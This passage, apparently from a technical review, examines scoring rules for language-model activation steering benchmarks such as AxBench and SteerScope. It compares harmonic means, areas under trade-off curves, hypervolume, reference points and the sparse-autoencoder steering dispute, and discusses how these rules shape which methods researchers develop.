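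A binary search over strengths from 0 to 10 finds where coherence meets the target. At each step, it measures coherence at the midpoint of the range and continues in the upper half if coherence is above the target, or in the lower half otherwise. It stops when the range is narrower than 0.01 or it reaches a set number of steps. Interpolating between the two results on either side of the target then gives the trait score. For example, if coherence is 84 and the trait score is 70 at one strength, and coherence is 76 and the trait score is 90 at the next, the interpolated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 80.

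These are some of their results, averaged over the three traits. S-PSR is a version of A-PSR that steers only one layer. The trained vector is one vector applied to every token with equal strength.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, at coherence 80 | Llama-3.1-8B, at prompting's coherence | Qwen2.5-7B, at coherence 80 | Qwen2.5-7B, at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
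| Trained vector | 88.4 | 44.0 | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| S-PSR | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| A-PSR | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

On Llama, S-PSR scores 98.8 and prompting scores 95.7, but these scores aren't directly comparable because prompting's coherence score was above 80. When the two methods are equally coherent, S-PSR falls to 74.7, well below prompting.

On Qwen, difference in means scores higher than the trained vector at a coherence of 80 but lower at the coherence that prompting reaches. Their curves cross, so the ranking depends on how much incoherence the reader will accept. A-PSR has the highest score in all four columns, so its rank among these methods doesn't depend on the choice of coherence level.

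Fixing the strength instead of the damage can make a method look useless. In a separate test of formatting instructions, *Steer Like the LLM* used a strength of 1 for all of its own methods, because the rival method sets its strength automatically. With a trained single-layer vector, Phi-3-mini followed 11.6% of the instructions, slightly less than the 11.9% it followed without steering, and its coherence was almost unchanged. Testing only one strength doesn't show whether the vector fails at this task or just needs a higher strength.

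### The area under a trade-off curve

An area summarizes the whole curve without requiring anyone to pick an operating point. None of the papers above uses an area for its main comparison. Wu and colleagues plot curves but rank methods by their scores at the chosen strengths. Yang and colleagues compare curves by dominance, which leaves some pairs unranked, and *Steer Like the LLM* reports two points from each curve. An area would rank every pair, but it requires a choice that matters a great deal.

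To compute it, let G(d) be the largest gain that a method can reach with damage of at most d. The area up to a cut-off c is:

A(c) = the area under G(d) between d = 0 and d = c

Dividing A(c) by c gives the average of G(d) for damage limits d between 0 and c. This is the gain a user could expect if their damage limit were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Scoring by area is therefore like averaging the scores from many hard limits.

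If a method has only one setting, G(d) is zero until d reaches the method's damage, and then it equals the method's gain. The area is a rectangle:

A(c) = gain × (c − damage)

The area is zero if the damage is above the cut-off. For the four invented methods, three cut-offs give three different winners:

| Method | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.40 | Cut-off 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
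| Mild | 0.090 | 0.190 | 0.490 |
| Medium | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.630 |
| Strong | 0.018 | 0.194 | 0.722 |

The strength with the largest area changes at cut-offs where two areas are equal. For example, Mild and Medium tie at the cut-off c where 0.50 × (c − 0.02) = 0.70 × (c − 0.10), which gives c = 0.30. Weak has the largest area only below about 0.022, Mild from there to 0.30, Medium from 0.30 to about 0.49, and Strong above that.

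A cut-off c therefore works like a hidden penalty weight. A small increase in damage cancels out a small increase in gain when the extra gain divided by the extra damage equals the method's gain / (c − damage). For Medium, this weight is 7 with a cut-off of 0.20 but only 0.78 with a cut-off of 1.0. Researchers who report the area under the whole curve are choosing a very low weight, perhaps without realizing it.

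Scoring by area up to a cut-off of 0.20 also gives different results from setting a hard limit of 0.20 on average damage. Strong wins under the hard limit because its damage of 0.18 is just inside. It has the second-smallest area because only users with limits between 0.18 and 0.20 would benefit from it. Scoring by area gives developers less reason to tune their methods to fall just inside a limit.

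### Areas that reward unusable settings

The area under the whole curve includes levels of damage that nobody would accept. Suppose a new method gains 0.90 but cuts accuracy from 0.80 to 0.40 and safety from 0.95 to 0.55. Its damage is 0.40, so its area with a cut-off of 1.0 is 0.90 × (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.54. That is more than Mild's 0.49, although Mild loses only 0.02 on each metric.

Part of the area covers damage levels that no method can reach. The unsteered model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a safety score of 0.95, so a method that reduced both to zero would have the maximum possible damage, 0.875. A cut-off of 1.0 still counts the region from 0.875 to 1.0, where the method with the largest gain adds the most area.

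A partial area stops at the largest damage users would tolerate. Evaluations of medical tests often use one because the area under the full curve includes false-alarm rates that would make a test useless. With a damage cut-off of 0.40 or less, the new method's area is zero.

The cut-off still needs a justification, as a hard limit does. A benchmark could show the results for several cut-offs, or report the range of cut-offs in which each method wins, as in the example above. If one method's curve is above another's at every damage level, that method has the larger area at every cut-off. The cut-off can therefore change which method wins only when the curves cross, as they did for difference in means and the trained vector on Qwen.

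### Filling the gaps between tested strengths

A benchmark tests only a few strengths, so its scoring rule has to specify how to treat the strengths between them. Suppose the developer of Medium tests three strengths in addition to the unsteered model. The setting used so far is strength 2.

| Strength | Damage | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

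The cautious approach credits the method only with settings that somebody tested. The curve is then a staircase, with a gain of 0.30 from a damage of 0.02 to 0.10 and a gain of 0.70 from there to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.20, the area is:

0.30 × 0.08 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.094

The alternative is to join the points with straight lines and compute the area under them. The cut-off then falls a third of the way from strength 2 to strength 3, where the gain is about 0.733, and the total area is about 0.115.

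When the benchmark tested Medium only at strength 2, Medium's area was 0.070, below Mild's 0.090. Medium now scores higher than Mild by either calculation, since joining Mild's point to the unsteered model with a straight line raises Mild's area only to 0.095. The ranking changed because the benchmark tested Medium at more strengths, not because Medium improved.

Under the staircase rule, testing another strength can never reduce the area. If Medium's developer also tests a setting with damage of 0.05 and a gain of 0.52, the staircase area rises from 0.094 to 0.105. The area under straight-line interpolation rises only from 0.115 to 0.117, so unequal grids affect it less.

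Unequal grids are a problem in published results. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues test FLAS at five strengths instead of 14, and fine-tuned models and prompt steering at only one. A staircase area computed from these results would disadvantage prompt steering simply because it has a single rectangle.

Straight lines are justified in practice because a company can reach any point on them by splitting its requests between two strengths, as in the earlier mixture of Mild and Strong. It can do the same with prompting by adding the steering prompt to only some requests. A single point is therefore joined to the unsteered model by a straight line, and the gain stays flat beyond that point. But splitting requests makes answers inconsistent, so a benchmark meant to reward consistency should use the staircase.

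A curve that joins the points in order of strength can double back on itself, because the target effect doesn't always rise with strength. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that as strength increased, the concept grade rose and then fell in the earlier of the two layers they steered on each model, while relevance fell throughout. When they held a sparse autoencoder's feature at a fixed value instead of adding a vector, low strengths had much the same effect as high ones. Using G(d), the best gain at or below each damage level, avoids this problem.

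Because G(d) takes the best result among several strengths, noise inflates the area, just as it inflates the best of 14 averages. The inflation is larger for methods with more strengths. A benchmark can reduce it by using half of its test items to find the best strength for each damage limit and the other half to measure gain and damage at that strength.

### Hypervolume and the reference point

Hypervolume extends the area to several methods or several kinds of damage. It measures the region of outcomes that at least one point in a set dominates, out to a chosen reference point, which is the worst outcome that still counts. For one method with a single damage score, a reference point at zero gain and damage c gives the staircase area A(c).

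For a set of methods, the hypervolume is the area under their combined staircase. With a cut-off of 0.20, the four invented methods together have:

0.05 × 0.019 + 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.70 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.115

This total is less than the sum of their separate areas because the rectangles overlap. A method's contribution is the amount by which the total would fall without it. Mild's contribution is 0.036, Medium's 0.016, Strong's 0.0036 and Weak's 0.001. If the cut-off moves to 1.0, Strong's contribution rises to 0.148 and the other three stay the same, because only the most damaging method on the frontier borders the extra space.

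Hypervolume can also keep the kinds of damage separate, which the average doesn't. For one method with losses in accuracy and safety, it is the volume of a box:

Volume = gain × (c − accuracy lost) × (c − safety lost)

| Method | Cut-off 0.40 on each loss | Cut-off 1.0 on each loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.008 | 0.050 |
| Mild | 0.072 | 0.480 |
| Medium | 0.063 | 0.567 |
| Strong | 0.017 | 0.566 |

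Strong does much worse here than it did on the area with a cut-off of 0.40, because its safety loss of 0.35 leaves a margin of only 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.35 or less, its volume would be zero. Because the margins are multiplied, one severe loss makes the volume small even when the other results are good.

Because the volume is a product, the target effect matters less as the number of off-target metrics grows. Suppose Mild loses 0.02 and Medium loses 0.10 on every off-target metric, and the cut-off is 0.20. With two metrics, Mild's volume is 2.3 times Medium's. With eleven, it is about 460 times Medium's, although each method's target effect and average damage are unchanged. A benchmark with as many metrics as SteerScope would do better to group them before computing a volume.

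**Moving the reference point can change the winner.** It is convenient to set the damage cut-off at the worst damage in the results, but the ranking then depends on which methods the benchmark includes. Among the four invented methods, Strong has the worst damage, 0.18. With this cut-off, Strong's area is zero and Mild wins with 0.080. Adding a useless method with damage of 0.50 raises the cut-off to 0.50, and Strong then wins with 0.282, just ahead of Medium's 0.280.

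The gain at the reference point also affects the ranking. Suppose users don't care about gains below 0.40. With a damage cut-off of 0.20, each area becomes (gain − 0.40) × (0.20 − damage), which is 0.018 for Mild, 0.030 for Medium and 0.010 for Strong. Medium now scores highest instead of Mild, and Weak has no area because its gain is too small. Benchmark designers should set both numbers before seeing any results, based on the smallest gain worth having and the largest damage users would accept.

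## How scoring rules influence which methods are developed and used

A scoring rule can influence which methods researchers build next, because a new method has to do well on a recognized benchmark. Research papers give good evidence of this, since several teams have designed, tuned or defended methods using AxBench's harmonic mean. There is much less public evidence about which steering methods companies use and why.

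### Building methods to beat prompting

Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every activation steering method in AxBench, and they presented this result partly as a challenge. They took the fairly good score of ReFT-r1, the method they introduced, as a sign that researchers could improve steering further if they had comprehensive benchmarks.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, took up that challenge. They suspected that earlier methods did badly because most of them change every token in the same way and in a single step. Their method, FLAS, trains a network that moves the activations in three smaller steps, computing a new direction for each token at each step. The network also takes a description of the concept as input, so it can steer towards concepts not in its training data.

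One paper uses the AxBench harmonic mean as its primary metric and justifies each part of its design with it. On the 2B model, steering in three steps scored 1.015 and steering in one step scored 0.837. Removing a training term that pushes the directions for different concepts apart lowered the score to 0.932.

On 100 concepts not seen in training, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. The 95% confidence interval for FLAS's 2B score is about ±0.046. If its 9B score is similarly uncertain, its 0.022 lead on that model could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues evaluated FLAS only on AxBench, which they list as a limitation, so their scores don't measure accuracy or refusals.

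*Steer Like the LLM* contains a clear case of tuning to the benchmark. A-PSR's training normally includes a term that stops the method from switching off on every token. Heyman and Vandeputte dropped this term for AxBench because it lowered performance there. They disclosed the change, and it is normal practice, but the version of A-PSR with the high AxBench score differs slightly from the one they tested elsewhere.

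AxBench also influences methods through its training data. A language model writes example responses that express each concept, using a template that Yang and colleagues reuse. The template instructs the model to write a response related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A method trained on these examples learns to force in mentions of the concept, which the concept grade rewards.

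A shared score lets researchers reuse earlier results instead of running every method again. The papers on FLAS and A-PSR both take their prompting scores of 0.731 and 1.075 from AxBench. This saves money and keeps comparisons consistent, but the prompting scores come from untuned prompts and stay fixed while developers keep tuning their own methods.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without supervision, to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time out of a dictionary of thousands. Another language model usually labels each feature afterwards, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A researcher who wants the model to talk about apples can then look for a feature labelled "apple" and increase its activation.

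AxBench ranked steering with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features far behind prompting, with an average score of 0.165 against 0.894. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes what the feature detects, which can differ from what it makes the model write. For example, strongly turning up a feature that responds to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence that ended in "primary". Another feature, associated with "hair", led the model to describe a girl with messy hair in a normal sentence.

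They therefore gave each feature an output score. To compute it, they list the 20 tokens that the feature's own weights favour most, give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and turn the feature up. The score measures how much probability the model now gives to the highest-ranked of those tokens. It takes about six seconds per feature. They then discarded the features with low scores and ran AxBench's test on the 9B model again:

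| Sparse autoencoder result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, original | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| New run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| New run, features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement. At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1, which scored 0.401. They remained well behind prompting, which scored about 1.07 at both layers.

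Much of the improvement came from rerunning the test, before any features were discarded. The rerun accounts for about 29% of the total increase at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Averaged over the two layers, the rerun doubled the original score, and filtering then multiplied it by 1.5.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the new run scored higher because they had to draw different instructions, or because the judge's grades are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini, and a different rule for choosing the steering strength. In addition, they averaged each grade over a concept's five test responses before taking the harmonic mean, rather than taking the harmonic mean of each response's grades first. This change can raise the score but never lower it. They copied the other methods' scores from AxBench, so their table compares results from two slightly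 different scoring rules.

Filtering also removes concepts from the score, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature. In the earlier experiments, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and the best AxBench results use a threshold of 0.1. The filtered score is therefore an average over the concepts that sparse autoencoders handle best, while the copied scores cover all the concepts. The filtered score is useful to someone who can choose among features, but less so to someone who needs a particular concept.

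Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as the features. They used Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity matched each tag and kept the 50 best matches on each forum. On several forums, these features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA but below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the original labels, perhaps because a one-word topic is easier for a model to understand, so part of the features' improvement may come from easier concepts.

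As a control, they reran the original setup with 100 random features and the original labels, but tuned each strength on more data. The results were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the extra tuning is unlikely to explain the improvement. Features chosen by their matching procedure did better than random ones even with the original labels, so the choice of features matters. Adding the output score from Arad and colleagues as a filter helped only modestly.

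The two reruns also suggest that the scoring rule may affect scores. Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's order of calculation and got similar scores to AxBench, while Arad and colleagues changed the order and got scores twice as high. The reruns also used different judges, instructions and layers, so the order of calculation is only one possible explanation. Better features probably account for about half of the increase that Arad and colleagues reported, and changes in how they ran and scored the test account for the rest.

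Jørgensen and Hansen also found errors by the judge, which gave a concept grade of 0 to several responses that clearly reflected the steered topic. One of these, steered towards training, was a text drawing of a house filled with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth). In a small trial, Danish students tended to grade some responses more generously than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

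Both sides of the dispute measured success by concept, relevance and fluency, so neither side's results can show how sparse autoencoders affect a model's knowledge or safety. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its sparse autoencoders, so the good results may be specific to Gemma.

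### A commercial tool that lowered accuracy

Sprejer and colleagues did measure knowledge in models steered with Goodfire's Auto Steer, a commercial tool built on sparse autoencoder features. A user types a request such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates examples that do and don't fit the request, finds the features that distinguish the two groups, and sets those features to new values.

Researchers tested 14 steering requests on 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and collected 9,576 responses from each model. GPT-4o-mini broke each request into criteria and graded every response against them. Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy from 64% to 46% on Llama-8B and from 86% to 73% on Llama-70B. With prompting, accuracy was 66% and 87%, respectively.

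Their verdict in favour of simple prompting is persuasive for the smaller model, but the results for Llama-70B need more care:

| Method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unsteered) | 3.089 | 4.945 | 0.855 |
| Simple prompting | 3.108 | 4.945 | 0.869 |
| Auto Steer | 3.571 | 3.894 | 0.734 |
| Prompting and Auto Steer combined | 3.333 | 4.413 | 0.790 |

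Prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.019 here, so it steered the model very little and did little damage. Dividing behaviour and coherence by 5 and taking the harmonic mean of the three columns gives 0.796 for prompting, 0.790 for the unsteered model, 0.769 for the combined method and 0.741 for Auto Steer. This rule makes leaving the model unsteered almost the best choice. A benchmark that required a behaviour gain of at least 0.1 would reject prompting on this model, and readers would then have to decide whether Auto Steer's larger change justified the damage it did.

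The damage also depended heavily on the request. On Llama-8B, steering towards a concise or diplomatic style left accuracy at about 61%, but steering towards an educational style cut it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Some of this loss may come from the model failing to finish the task rather than losing knowledge, because responses without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

Coherence grades would not have been a good substitute for the accuracy test. Incoherent responses were more often wrong, but coherence explained only about 9% of the variation in correctness (a correlation of about 0.30).

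Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at the vendor's default strength. They note that a lower strength might preserve more accuracy, and that the default may partly explain why the two models lost different amounts of it. Their results are good evidence against using Auto Steer at its default strength when accuracy matters, but weaker evidence about feature steering in general.

### Winning on one benchmark and not on another

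A method's lead can depend on what the score includes. For example, A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the 9B model. *Steer Like the LLM* attributes the lead to stronger expression of the concept and reports a noticeable drop in relevance on the 2B model.

The harmonic mean can favor a method that gives up relevance to mention the concept more often, because a concept grade of 0 makes the whole score 0. Suppose a prompted model always answers the user but mentions the concept only half the time. Half its responses get grades of 1, 2 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, the other half get 0, 2 and 2, and the average score is 0.75. Another method mentions the concept every time but drifts from the request, so every response gets 1, 1 and 2. It scores 1.2, although its relevance grade is half as high.

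When Yang and colleagues added up damage over eleven off-target metrics, A-PSR no longer had a clear lead, because it expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but also caused more damage.

The choice of benchmark can also determine which version of a method looks best. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one version of A-PSR to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt causes, and another to predict the text of successfully steered responses. They tested both on AxBench and on a set of formatting instructions, where the score is the share of instructions the model followed.

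| Method | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B | Formatting, 2B | Formatting, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR, matching activations | 0.871 | 1.120 | 61.2% | 71.3% |
| A-PSR, predicting text | 0.690 | 0.827 | 68.7% | 71.9% |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 66.8% | 85.7% |

On AxBench, the version that matches activations wins on both models, and the version that predicts text loses even to prompting. On formatting, the version that predicts text does better on the 2B model and ties on the 9B model. It also leads by 20 percentage points on Phi-3-mini and 7 on Mistral-7B. A team that cared only about formatting would probably have kept the version that AxBench ranks lower.

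Prompting followed more formatting instructions than either version of A-PSR on three of the four models. This is partly because five of the test's instruction types need extra information, such as how many sections to write, that A-PSR can't take in. With those types excluded, the text version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

FLAS also lost its lead in the tests by Yang and colleagues. On the 2B model, it raised the concept grade only slightly more than prompting did but lowered relevance six times as much. Training data may explain much of this. Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts, while Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 and found that it overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. AxBench's score doesn't account for how much data a method needs, so developers have little reason to reduce that need. Yang and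 colleagues measure data use separately, and found that A-PSR and FLAS need more examples per concept than simpler methods such as difference in means to approach their best scores.

### What each rule encourages developers to do

None of these papers shows a developer exploiting a scoring rule on purpose. The incentives below are inferences from how the rules work, except where a paper gives an example.

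**Harmonic means encourage developers to improve the included scores and ignore everything else.** Jørgensen and Hansen repeatedly adjusted the settings of their feature-labelling procedure to raise the concept grade alone, holding out one layer and four forums to guard against overfitting. But a higher AxBench score doesn't always mean a more useful answer. In one of their examples, a user asks for names for a video channel about applying to graduate school, and the model, steered towards dinosaurs, suggests dinosaur-themed names. The judge gave the answer 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5, well above prompting's average.

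**Benefit-to-damage ratios encourage weak steering.** Arad and colleagues chose the steering strengths that gave the highest ratio of concept-related words in the output to the output's perplexity. They list three features that had no measurable effect on the output. For all three, the ratio was highest at a strength of 0.2, the lowest of the 12 they tried, and the text shows no sign of steering. For three features that did affect the output, it was highest at strengths from 1.6 to 6. This did no harm in their study because they then discarded the features that didn't work. In a ranking of methods, the same rule could put a method that does almost nothing near the top.

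**Penalty weights encourage developers to fix whichever damage is easiest.** SteerScope weights its off-target metrics equally, so a method gets the same credit for smoother sentences as for better resistance to jailbreaks. A developer short of time would choose the easier improvement. The suite dates from 2026, and there is no public case of a developer doing this yet.

**Hard limits on collateral damage encourage developers to increase steering strength until they reach the limit.** The KL limit in *SteeringSafety* could have this effect, but in most cases the best setting was inside the limit, so developers would have gained nothing by increasing strength further.

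**Pareto frontiers encourage developers to choose measures on which their method does well.** ReFT-r1 formed the whole frontier on AxBench's plot, which left out fluency. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, but nothing suggests that they chose the axes to favor it, and their main ranking does include fluency.

**Areas under trade-off curves encourage developers to make methods work over a wide range of strengths.** This can help users who can't tune a method carefully and need one that tolerates mistakes. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS at randomly chosen strengths between 0.5 and 2 and describe its performance as stable up to 4. But for the 2B model at a strength of 4, the concept grade had risen to 1.33 while fluency had fallen to about 0.85 out of 2. A developer scored by area could also extend the range into settings like this, which few users would want.

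### Evidence on adoption

There is little public evidence that a benchmark ranking has led a company to adopt or drop a steering method. Sprejer and colleagues call Auto Steer widely used but give no figures, and they don't report whether Goodfire or its customers changed anything after the results. They advise against using current feature steering for tasks that can't tolerate lower performance, and Jørgensen and Hansen give similar advice. Neither paper describes a decision that anyone made because of this advice.

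The evidence that scoring rules influence research is better. A-PSR and FLAS, which both beat prompting on AxBench, appeared at leading machine learning conferences in 2026, although this doesn't show that they were accepted because of their scores. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope partly to correct AxBench's narrow coverage of side effects, but they kept AxBench's judge prompts and training data templates. They also used its harmonic mean to choose each method's steering strength for several tests.

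Companies fund some of this work. Heyman and Vandeputte work at Nokia Bell Labs, and Arad did part of her research during an internship at Amazon. This shows that companies are interested in steering, but not that they use these methods in products.

A company may also choose a method for reasons that no score measures. FLAS needs a separate trained network for every base model and some extra computation for each response, while a prompt works on any model. The rankings come mostly from Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models behind most commercial assistants. FLAS also worked on Qwen3-4B, another small model, where it scored 0.960 on unseen concepts.

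If a company did follow a ranking, the scoring rule could determine which method it bought or built. For example, in tests by Yang and colleagues on the 2B model, A-PSR beat prompting on the harmonic mean but lost to it with penalty weights of 1.
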